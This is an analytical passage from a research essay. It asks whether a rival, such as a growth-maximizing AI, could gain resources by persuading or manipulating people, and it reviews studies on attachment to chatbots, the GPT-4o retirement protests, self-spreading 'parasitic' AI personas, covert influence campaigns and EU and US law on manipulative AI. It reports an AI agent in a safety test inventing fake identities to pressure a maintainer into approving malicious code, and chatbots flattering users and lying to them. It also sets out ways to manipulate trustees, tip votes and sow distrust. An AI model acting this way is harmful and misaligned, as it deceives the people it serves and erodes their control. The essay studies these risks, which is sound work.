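The records from Claude can't show whether chatbots make people dependent or dependent people seek out chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, about two and a half hours in total, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start.

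But Fang and colleagues did not randomize how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The team randomized the topic and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, but had no comparison group without a chatbot. People given the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for those given text. Yet engaging-voice users were less dependent than text users once the researchers adjusted for time spent. Dependence was low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

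*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about causes, because the researchers varied the AI's behaviour. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

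After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. But over the month, users of the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. Giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one produced about one extra case of this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it took only 11 people.

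The month of warm conversation brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. The warm AI's appeal also faded, which supports Sharma's concern about training on approval, since users would rate the AI higher when they first met it than they would a month later.

Attachment may depend on repeated conversations. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and a month later the warm versions had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. The comparison with daily users is imperfect, because the daily users answered at the end of their four weeks of conversations, while any effect of a single conversation had a month to fade. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, however, there was no sign that repeated arguments had a cumulative effect.

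Researchers have mainly had to rely on surveys to study longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 of these had stopped using it. People who had used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later and to tell it personal things. At the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

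The link to well-being was very small, and well over half the participants didn't return. Zhang and colleagues also measured well-being and time with other people in the same survey, so unhappiness may have come first and led people to spend less time with others. The study shows that companion use can last for a year, but gives only weak evidence that it harms people.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

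On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. In about 27% of them, users expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and in 13% they said their work depended on it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

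The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. Many users objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found a similar mixture. Users valued what they had built up with the model over time, but also questioned whether its replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had treated them reasonably.

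The second campaign failed. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that some users tried to build their own versions of the model. Others wrote after the shutdown that they were grieving, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* (2026).

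By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to an OpenAI figure repeated in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This may understate its popularity, since people on free accounts could no longer choose it. ChatGPT has so many users that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

People also have such feelings about AIs other than GPT-4o. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active users of the companion app Replika expect to mourn their AI more than any other technology that researchers asked about, and only a pet ranks higher.

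A human-centered coalition that wanted to shut down a rival's AI could face similar opposition. Users could oppose the shutdown just because they wanted their own chatbot back, even if they didn't share the rival's goal of growth or know about it. The GPT-4o campaigns suggest that a small, committed group can delay a shutdown but may not be able to prevent it. A coalition that needed a parliamentary majority might find such a group harder to ignore than OpenAI did, since OpenAI could act alone.

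### Personas that users help to spread

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes people who post online on behalf of an AI persona, a consistent character that a chatbot plays. In a typical case, a GPT-4o user announced in spring 2025 that their AI had "awakened" and began posting AI-written manifestos about spirals and consciousness instead of their usual content. Many of these users then shared "seeds", prompts that produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", collections of text that let someone recreate a particular persona on another system. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

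If this happens as Lopez describes, it resembles the model of persuasion and growth, in which converts help win more converts. Users promoted the personas, so no company or government had to. Lopez thinks the personas most likely spread without any deliberate plan, as biological parasites do.

Lopez gathered the cases by hand, looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. This is a reasonable way to discover a pattern, but it is a poor guide to how common the pattern is, because people who talked to such personas privately or soon lost interest would not appear. Lopez had few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea. Drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible, but there was no comparison group to confirm this.

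One reader questioned the word "parasitic". The reader argued that people who believe they are helping a conscious being in trouble have an understandable reason to post strange texts, and that calling them infected hosts explains no more than calling Christians infected hosts would. Lopez replied that good intentions don't prevent harm, and that the chatbots had also encouraged many users' sense of their own importance. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that accounts of the personas have been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites predicts.

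The effects were often temporary. Many users lost faith after the AI told them too obvious a lie, and the phenomenon declined noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Lopez thinks the removal probably caused the decline. If so, the spread depended heavily on one product that its maker could withdraw. A rival running its own model would have no reason to withdraw it.

### Whether a rival could direct attachment

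Kirk and colleagues made people more attached to a chatbot by adjusting a single setting, its warmth, so whoever controls a chatbot can evidently do the same. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the most effective setting, so a rival might not gain much by making its chatbot warmer.

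Attachment also doesn't guarantee obedience. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions raised a combined measure of reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, by less than 3 points out of 100. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews other experiments, which found that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation but seldom adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly. None of these studies tested whether an attached user would hand over savings or vote against their own interests.

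OpenAI's experience suggests that such attachment is hard to redirect. The company had good reason to want GPT-4o's admirers to become attached to GPT-5 instead, but many refused. Wu describes another attempt, in which ChatGPT began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Users complained about this too. If a rival used a beloved chatbot to sell its investment fund, users might similarly notice the change and resent it.

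A growth maximizer might not need to redirect anything, though, because attached users have already shown that they will pay for an AI, help it spread and oppose its removal. Such a system would have a harder time getting them to do things unrelated to the AI.

There is less evidence that attachment changes what people value in the long run. Kirk and colleagues did find that after four weeks, people who had used the warm versions were more inclined to think AI systems in general are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, though most still thought they weren't. A single conversation had no such effect. The researchers didn't check whether the belief lasted after people stopped using the AI, and believing an AI is conscious is not the same as wanting it to control more resources. But a trustee who thought of the fund's AI adviser as a conscious friend might hesitate to replace it, even after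 the other trustees had caught it favouring the firm.

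## From changed minds to lost control of resources

The teachers haven't lost anything yet when a trustee comes to admire the investment firm. A rival can turn changed minds into resources in three main ways: winning over a few people who control a lot, tipping a vote, or spreading distrust until members leave the coalition.

### Converting people who control a lot

Executives, officials and trustees control far more than they own. Suppose the pension fund holds $20 billion, and its investment director can place up to 2% of it with any one firm without asking the board. Winning over the director would get the investment firm $400 million, even if the director has little savings. To get the rest, the firm would need the votes of five of the nine trustees.

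The gain depends on how much a person can hand over before someone else objects. A converted chief executive can do little if the board reviews every large payment. Manipulation works best where one person has wide authority and nobody can reverse their decisions.

The rival may not need to change what the person wants, because pressure or impersonation can be enough. The legal news service Out-Law reported that during a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent created fake online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer noticed and refused.

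### Tipping a vote

Suppose 1,000 delegates, elected by the teachers, vote on whether to merge the fund into the firm. At first 520 oppose the merger and 480 support it. If 21 opponents change their minds, it passes by 501 to 499. The firm gains all the savings by converting just over 2% of the delegates.

If each delegate separately controlled a thousandth of the money, those 21 converts would bring the firm only 2.1% of it, as in the model of persuasion and growth. But the 480 supporters could then have handed over their 48% without anyone else's approval. A vote protects everybody's savings until the firm wins a majority, which can then hand over all of them.

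The firm could also win by discouraging opponents from voting. If 41 of them stay at home, the merger passes by 480 to 479. That is about twice as many people as the firm would need to convert, but persuading someone that voting is pointless may be easier than persuading them to like the firm.

A two-thirds rule changes whom the firm has to persuade. The table starts from the same 520 opponents and 480 supporters of the firm and assumes everyone votes.

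| Decision | Votes the firm needs | Opponents it must convert |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the merger by simple majority | 501 | 21 |
| Approve the merger by two thirds | 667 | 187 |
| Defeat a ban on the firm that needs two thirds | 334 | None |

In the trial on basic income, one open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. If 21% of the firm's conversations with opponents converted them, it would need about 100 conversations to win a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, it could talk to all 520 opponents and still gain only about 109 of the 187 votes it needs. It would also have to win over people who strongly oppose the merger, not just those who are nearly undecided.

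The same threshold helps the firm when the coalition wants to act against it. With 480 supporters, the firm can block a ban without persuading anyone. Even if its support fell to 300, it would need to persuade only 34 more people.

Voting also limits the strategy-stealing assumption. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagined a future in which the people who still care about the truth own less than 1% of global wealth. Each could keep their share by having an AI that invests as well as anyone else's. But if everyone voted on how to use the stars, this minority would lose, because it could not copy the majority's advantage in numbers.

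### Spreading distrust

A rival can weaken a coalition without winning anyone over to its own goals. Suppose a coalition of seven equal members holds 70% of all resources and a growth maximizer holds the other 30%. A rumour that some members are secretly selling the others' data leads all seven to split up. The maximizer still has 30%, but it is now three times as large as any opponent.

A split does less harm while the rival is small. In Taylor's proof, groups as large as the rival copy its strategy independently. Each of the seven members could do this alone against a rival with 1% of all resources, but none could against a rival with 30%. They would also find it harder to agree on and enforce rules against it.

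Distrust may be easier to spread than a new goal. A rival seeking converts has to make growth sound attractive, whereas one trying to divide a group can tell each member something different, and some of it may be true. Even a false accusation uses up the group's resources if members respond by spending more on checking one another.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

Covert political campaigns are a useful test of these routes because they target people who never agreed to take part in a study. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed that October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, the first it had considered high-impact.

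The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators got real work from these researchers by paying them, without changing their views.

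They also forged documents and recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to reveal that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it.

Another of their schemes reached a politician in Europe. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. This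 politician may have needed little persuading, and the suggestion was still far from becoming law.

The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles about the war between the United States and Iran in roughly a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators' own social media comments also received few likes, views or replies. Some placements were less impressive than they sound, such as one invented journalist's post in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without staff review.

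OpenAI's ratings mostly reflect how far a campaign's material spread. An official denial shows that a government thought people might believe a story, but not how many did. The Russian operators' reports to their superiors are no more reliable, since the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

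Most campaigns spread much less. OpenAI describes a network that posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. None of the comments its investigators found had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most had none. Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, used copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. It also seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

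OpenAI found that campaigns reached more people when they placed stories in established media than when they relied on fake accounts. This fits the first route, in which a rival targets a few people who control a lot, because an editor controls access to many readers. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, while the Iranians used it to polish articles that editors then accepted. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

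### Influence against economic competitors

The Russian and Iranian campaigns had political aims, so they provide little evidence about whether influence can replace economic competition. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a closer case, in which two groups of ChatGPT users, probably based in China, tried to influence American attitudes to AI. One group posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to a network of fake accounts whose supposed owners falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen.

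If people had believed the story about stolen data, some might have left OpenAI for a competitor. But most of the posts received little or no visible attention, and OpenAI found no sign that any real account with a large following had repeated the story. The complaints about electricity prices drew on a real public debate, so their separate effect is hard to measure. The news site CyberScoop points out that OpenAI isn't neutral, because it wants to build data centres, but also that the company did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to them.

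OpenAI compares these campaigns with earlier ones against mining companies. In 2022 a pro-China network used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant it planned in Texas. The network then targeted two North American companies that had announced new production. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that the network was trying to protect China's dominance of the rare earths market. OpenAI doesn't report that any of the three companies lost money or abandoned a project as a result.

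Influence clearly worked for the tobacco industry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the industry's decades-long campaign as an example of a business using economic power to shape government policy and public attitudes. The industry could afford the campaign because it was already selling a profitable product.

None of these cases shows influence replacing economic competition. Tobacco companies paid for influence with money they had earned, and the rare earths campaigns defended a lead that China already had. In AI, where OpenAI considers the United States ahead, influence might have substituted for a better product, but the campaign failed. China was also making AI a priority of its new five-year plan at the time. A convincing case would need a rival that earned no more than others but gained resources by changing their owners' minds, and some evidence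 that the owners would otherwise have kept those resources.

The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that it can't happen. OpenAI sees what people do with its own models, and it has reported that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models run on operators' own computers. Investigators are also more likely to find clumsy campaigns than careful ones. And all these operators were people using AI as an assistant, not capable AI systems planning their own campaigns.

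### The cultural argument for gradual disempowerment

The tobacco example is part of a larger argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose control even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

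The argument about culture bears most directly on persuasion. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting weaknesses in human psychology. In the past, an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI could remove this limit by producing and spreading ideas itself, and by keeping the economy running however badly people were doing. It could also develop new versions of an idea faster than people learn to resist them.

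Culture shapes the preferences people bring to elections and markets. The teachers might keep their votes and savings but come to believe that a pension fund should grow as large as possible. Their institutions would then pursue that growth on their behalf. No rival has to plan this, because a belief that suits growing companies may spread with those companies' money. That money would buy influence, which would bring in more money to buy further influence.

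Sahoo (2026) extends the argument in *Memetic Capture*, calling culture the critical system of the three. "Memetic capture" means that AI gradually takes over how communities create, choose, pass on and dispute ideas, until people can no longer recognise what they have lost. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops mattering, but a change in their values just feels like wanting something else. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations offer too little protection because they all depend on people noticing that something is wrong.

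This would be a serious problem for the pension fund, but there is little evidence for it. Sahoo cites a 2014 work for the claim that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results. The idea is also hard to test, because contented people might have been manipulated or might have changed their minds for good reasons. And the loss stays hidden only if nearly everyone changes. Dai noticed when people close to him adopted beliefs he thought absurd, and teachers who kept their old values could object to the new ones.

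Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, give some support to the premise that culture and individual thinking shape each other. They cite experiments in which people passed ideas along a chain, and a minority's version could replace the majority's if it suited human minds better. That resembles asymmetric persuasion, though it doesn't show that the idea of growth has this advantage. They also argue that AI makes culture harder to predict, because the systems researchers use to measure culture are now changing it. A rival that tried to steer a whole culture towards growth might therefore get a quite different result.

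### Davidson's doubts

Davidson doubted that people who stayed rich would lose control of their culture. AI systems might produce most of what people read and watch, but people would still choose what to pay for. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people who were flourishing. He thought all humans losing power despite solving alignment was about ten times less likely than a few people taking extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

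His argument about status may protect a culture better than a coalition. If a growth maximizer manipulates some owners out of their savings, the others may learn from the example, but the maximizer still has the money. The damage depends on how much the early victims owned and how quickly everyone else learned.

In a comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit objected that Davidson treated people's preferences as given. Culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it can influence what they buy. Kulveit thought that anonymous social media accounts, whose owners had hardly any money, were already influencing the views of the world's richest man. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that harmful ideas had generally reduced this man's power. Neither offered measurements. If Kulveit is right, people can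 have influence without wealth, but the accounts' owners did not gain control of the man's fortune.

Another commenter questioned whether spending more on culture would bring much advantage. If a small part of the world's resources is enough to make content almost as engaging as it can be, a side with 1% of the funding could compete with one that had 99%. People would then choose the message they preferred. This would help the human side if its values were attractive, but it would equally help a small rival with a catchy ideology.

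### Whether owners would notice and ask for help

A different critic of the paper argued that owners with wise, aligned AI advisers would foresee the danger. Before changing how their company worked, board members could ask their advisers whether the board would still be in control afterwards. Wanting to keep their own power would be reason enough, so they would not need to be public-spirited or coordinate with other companies. The critic did not object to AI making the decisions, provided people still determined what happened to the profits.

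Defenders of the paper doubted that leaders have this much freedom. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution more than directing it, and may lose the job by resisting what it needs to compete. Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader pointed out that British kings noticed they were losing power, since Charles I fought Parliament to keep it and was beheaded.

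If leaders mostly serve their institutions, a rival would gain less by converting a leader than by changing what the institution rewards.

Owners also need an adviser that tells them unwelcome truths. Davidson argued against his own view by describing a scenario in which people prefer AI systems that flatter them, and developers stop selling truthful ones because those make the developers look bad. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still didn't consider it a major threat. Customers can check many of an AI's answers, which should reward honesty, and developers' employees would want truthful systems for themselves.

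Even a truthful adviser might not help someone who has already changed their mind. A trustee the firm has convinced may see no reason to ask the adviser whether the merger is a mistake, or may ask only how to complete it. The other eight trustees can still ask, so the fund is most likely to notice a mistake before the firm has won over five trustees.

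## Laws against manipulative AI and whether they reach rivals

Trustees who catch the investment firm manipulating their colleagues can vote against the merger but can't make the firm stop, though a regulator may be able to. The most direct law is the European Union's AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation. Other countries mostly rely on consumer protection law, narrower rules about chatbots, and criminal laws aimed at foreign governments. All of these laws depend on there being someone to punish, so they work worst against a rival with no owner.

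### What the EU ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, bans selling, supplying or using an AI system when four things are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
3. They appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision that person would not otherwise have made.
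4. The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain each element of the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes too briefly for anyone to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI that impersonates someone to mislead others about who they are dealing with. Manipulative techniques typically exploit a bias or a psychological weakness, and a technique can count as manipulative even if the target knows about it but can't resist it.

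The ban applies even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission points out that an AI can learn manipulative methods from its training data, or from human feedback that happens to reward them. The ban is therefore wider than Google DeepMind's definition, which covers only deliberate influence. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the maker has taken suitable precautions.

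The objective can belong to the company that makes the AI, the company that uses it, or the AI system itself. The effect is enough even if there is no such objective. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot meant to keep people healthy encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if users could predictably follow this advice and have heart attacks, and the maker has done nothing to prevent it.

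Regulators normally judge whether a system distorts decisions by considering how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the AI tailors its messages to one person, they can consider that person's reaction instead, which would suit a campaign against nine trustees. They can act before anyone has made a bad decision, but they need evidence that the technique can cause one.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can reverse it. Harm to people other than the person manipulated also counts, so a regulator could rely on the teachers' losses even if the trustees lost nothing. A contract that permanently gave away the savings would be a clearer case of significant harm than a poor investment the fund could sell next year.

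The European Commission says the ban covers AI companion apps that use emotional cues to make people dependent on them in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission excludes companions with a human-like personality that simply make people more engaged, provided that they aren't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

### Extra protection for vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the AI's objective or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. But the regulator doesn't have to show that the AI appreciably impaired an informed decision, because the law treats these people as already less able to protect themselves.

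This ban would cover an AI that targets deceptive investment schemes at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. It would not cover advertising that selects people by phone model or city size, because those details don't identify a specific vulnerable group. Nor does it cover exploiting loneliness, since anyone can be lonely, although doing so may still break Article 5(1)(a).

Some retired teachers would have this extra protection, but most trustees probably wouldn't, even though they control far more money. The law identifies vulnerable people by how easily someone could exploit them, while a rival would also consider how much those people control.

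### Lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't cover honest persuasion. According to the European Commission, a lawful persuader is open about the AI's aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people decide for themselves. Advertising isn't manipulative merely because AI personalises it. The investment firm can therefore use AI to send each trustee its audited results and argue that a pension fund should grow as large as possible.

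Article 5 leaves much of AI's persuasive power untouched. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI beat champion debaters mainly by making more checkable claims, and Article 5 doesn't limit how many true claims a persuader can make. False claims may break the law, and so may true claims presented in a misleading way, since the Court of Justice has ruled in consumer cases that accurate information can be misleading. That reasoning might cover the AI in Costello's study that promoted conspiracy theories using real facts without their context.

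A regulator would also have to show that the banned technique led to the decision. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance study, an AI told to manipulate people changed only slightly more minds than one that had a hidden goal but no such instruction. A defendant could cite that small difference to argue that the manipulative methods had little effect.

Laws might do better to target the hidden goal, because a lawful persuader is supposed to disclose its aims. But the study didn't test how people would have chosen if the AI had told them which fund it favoured. In the experiments with American, Canadian and Polish voters, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them and many still changed their minds, so a firm that disclosed its AI's goal might lose little influence.

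### Slow changes in values

The Commission's account of distorted behaviour includes influence on how people form values, opinions and beliefs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply. A changed value isn't on the list of harms, and it matters legally only if it leads to a decision that causes significant harm of a recognised kind. The Commission accepts that wider damage to society can add to such harm, but doesn't treat a change in values as sufficient. Even when it warns in its guidelines that AI could shape children's values, it identifies the harm as physical and psychological.

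Suppose the teachers slowly come to admire growth and vote to merge their fund into the firm. If their pensions fall, they have suffered a financial loss. But if the firm keeps paying the same pensions and takes control of the rest of the fund, they may have no loss that a regulator could easily measure, even though the human-centered coalition has lost the power to decide how to use that money.

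Manipulation can be illegal even if it works slowly. The European Commission counts cumulative effects, notes that psychological harm can build up over time, and sets no deadline for harm to appear. Proving the cause is difficult, though, because the AI's maker isn't responsible for outside influences that it couldn't foresee or control. Over five years, a teacher's views might also change because of a new job, a divorce or a stock market boom.

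The eight-week trial of covert persuasion needed a randomly chosen comparison group to measure the tiny effect. A regulator investigating a real campaign would seldom have one, and would also have to explain how such a small influence on each person had "appreciably" impaired their judgment. Even so, small shifts across many people can decide a vote.

### Fines, exclusions and enforcement so far

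The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking it.

For a firm with a turnover of €500 million, both limits come to €35 million. If managing the teachers' savings would earn the firm €80 million a year, the maximum fine would be less than half a year's income from the deal. The fine alone might not deter a growth maximizer, particularly one that expected to escape detection. An order to stop using the system, or a court judgment cancelling the merger, could cost the firm much more.

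The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. A company that sells the same system for civilian use must follow the Act. The Act also doesn't cover research before a product's release or impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, although criminal use never counts as purely personal. Article 5 still applies to systems released under an open-source licence.

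The ban also applies to companies outside the EU. Providers must obey it if they sell or supply their systems in the EU, and both providers and deployers must obey it if people in the EU use their systems' output.

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. By early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, none had announced any action under Article 5. This is weak evidence about how well the ban works, because the powers were only about six months old. But the Commission has told regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the Act's highest fines.

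Enforcement is also divided among regulators. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would have several bodies enforce the bans, with the central bank covering the financial services it regulates. If a single campaign used an investment adviser, a social network and stolen personal data, each regulator might see only part of it.

### The changes of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left the wording of both manipulation bans unchanged. It also banned AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The Commission hadn't proposed these new bans, which came from the Council and the European Parliament, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation entered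 into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The new bans should be easier to enforce than the ones on manipulation. A regulator can examine what the system produces, then ask whether its maker intended that output or failed to take adequate precautions. Nobody has to prove that an image distorted a decision or caused significant harm. Lawmakers could write similar rules against specific manipulative acts, such as forging a company's accounts with AI. A rival might then switch to methods the rules don't cover, which is the weakness Byrnes saw in definitions of manipulation.

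The European Union also gave more power to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. The AI Office alone now enforces the Act against companies that build both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, with some exceptions, including certain systems from financial institutions. It is also solely responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to AI systems, and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

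National authorities still oversee most other companies that use these systems. If the investment firm used a popular chatbot to manipulate the trustees, a national regulator would investigate the firm while the AI Office investigated the chatbot's maker.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 5 applies to AI systems in use or on the market. The AI Act separately requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how they can do this. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

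The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition fits the threat to a human-centered coalition better than Article 5 does. It covers distorted beliefs even before anyone acts on them, and it includes the decision-makers a rival would target for what they control. Signatories are supposed to test what a model can do and decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing the model, so these duties apply even if nobody has been harmed.

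However, the code bans nothing, and it places no duties on an investment firm that only uses someone else's model. Meta refused to sign it. The European Union says such codes have limited legal effect, and following one doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. The code also deals with risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, so a plot against one pension fund would probably be too small.

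### American, Chinese and British rules

The Federal Trade Commission enforces an American ban on deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Invented investment returns would clearly qualify, but months of flattery would be harder to fit into either category.

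The First Amendment limits how much further American law can go. Governments can punish fraud and misleading advertising, but political speech has strong protection even when it is false. For this reason, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material in October 2024. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech, though in May 2025 a Florida judge declined to treat them as such at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. An American ban on AI that promotes growth as a value would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

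State laws are more specific. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. An AI that talked trustees into a foolish but lawful merger wouldn't break it. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide that they are artificial to deceive people about a purchase or an election. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable person might mistake them for human, and lets injured users sue.

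In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft would bar providers from using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and from making it a design goal to replace human relationships or control users' psychology. These rules come closer than American law to addressing the slow attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured, but they might not cover an AI investment adviser with no personality.

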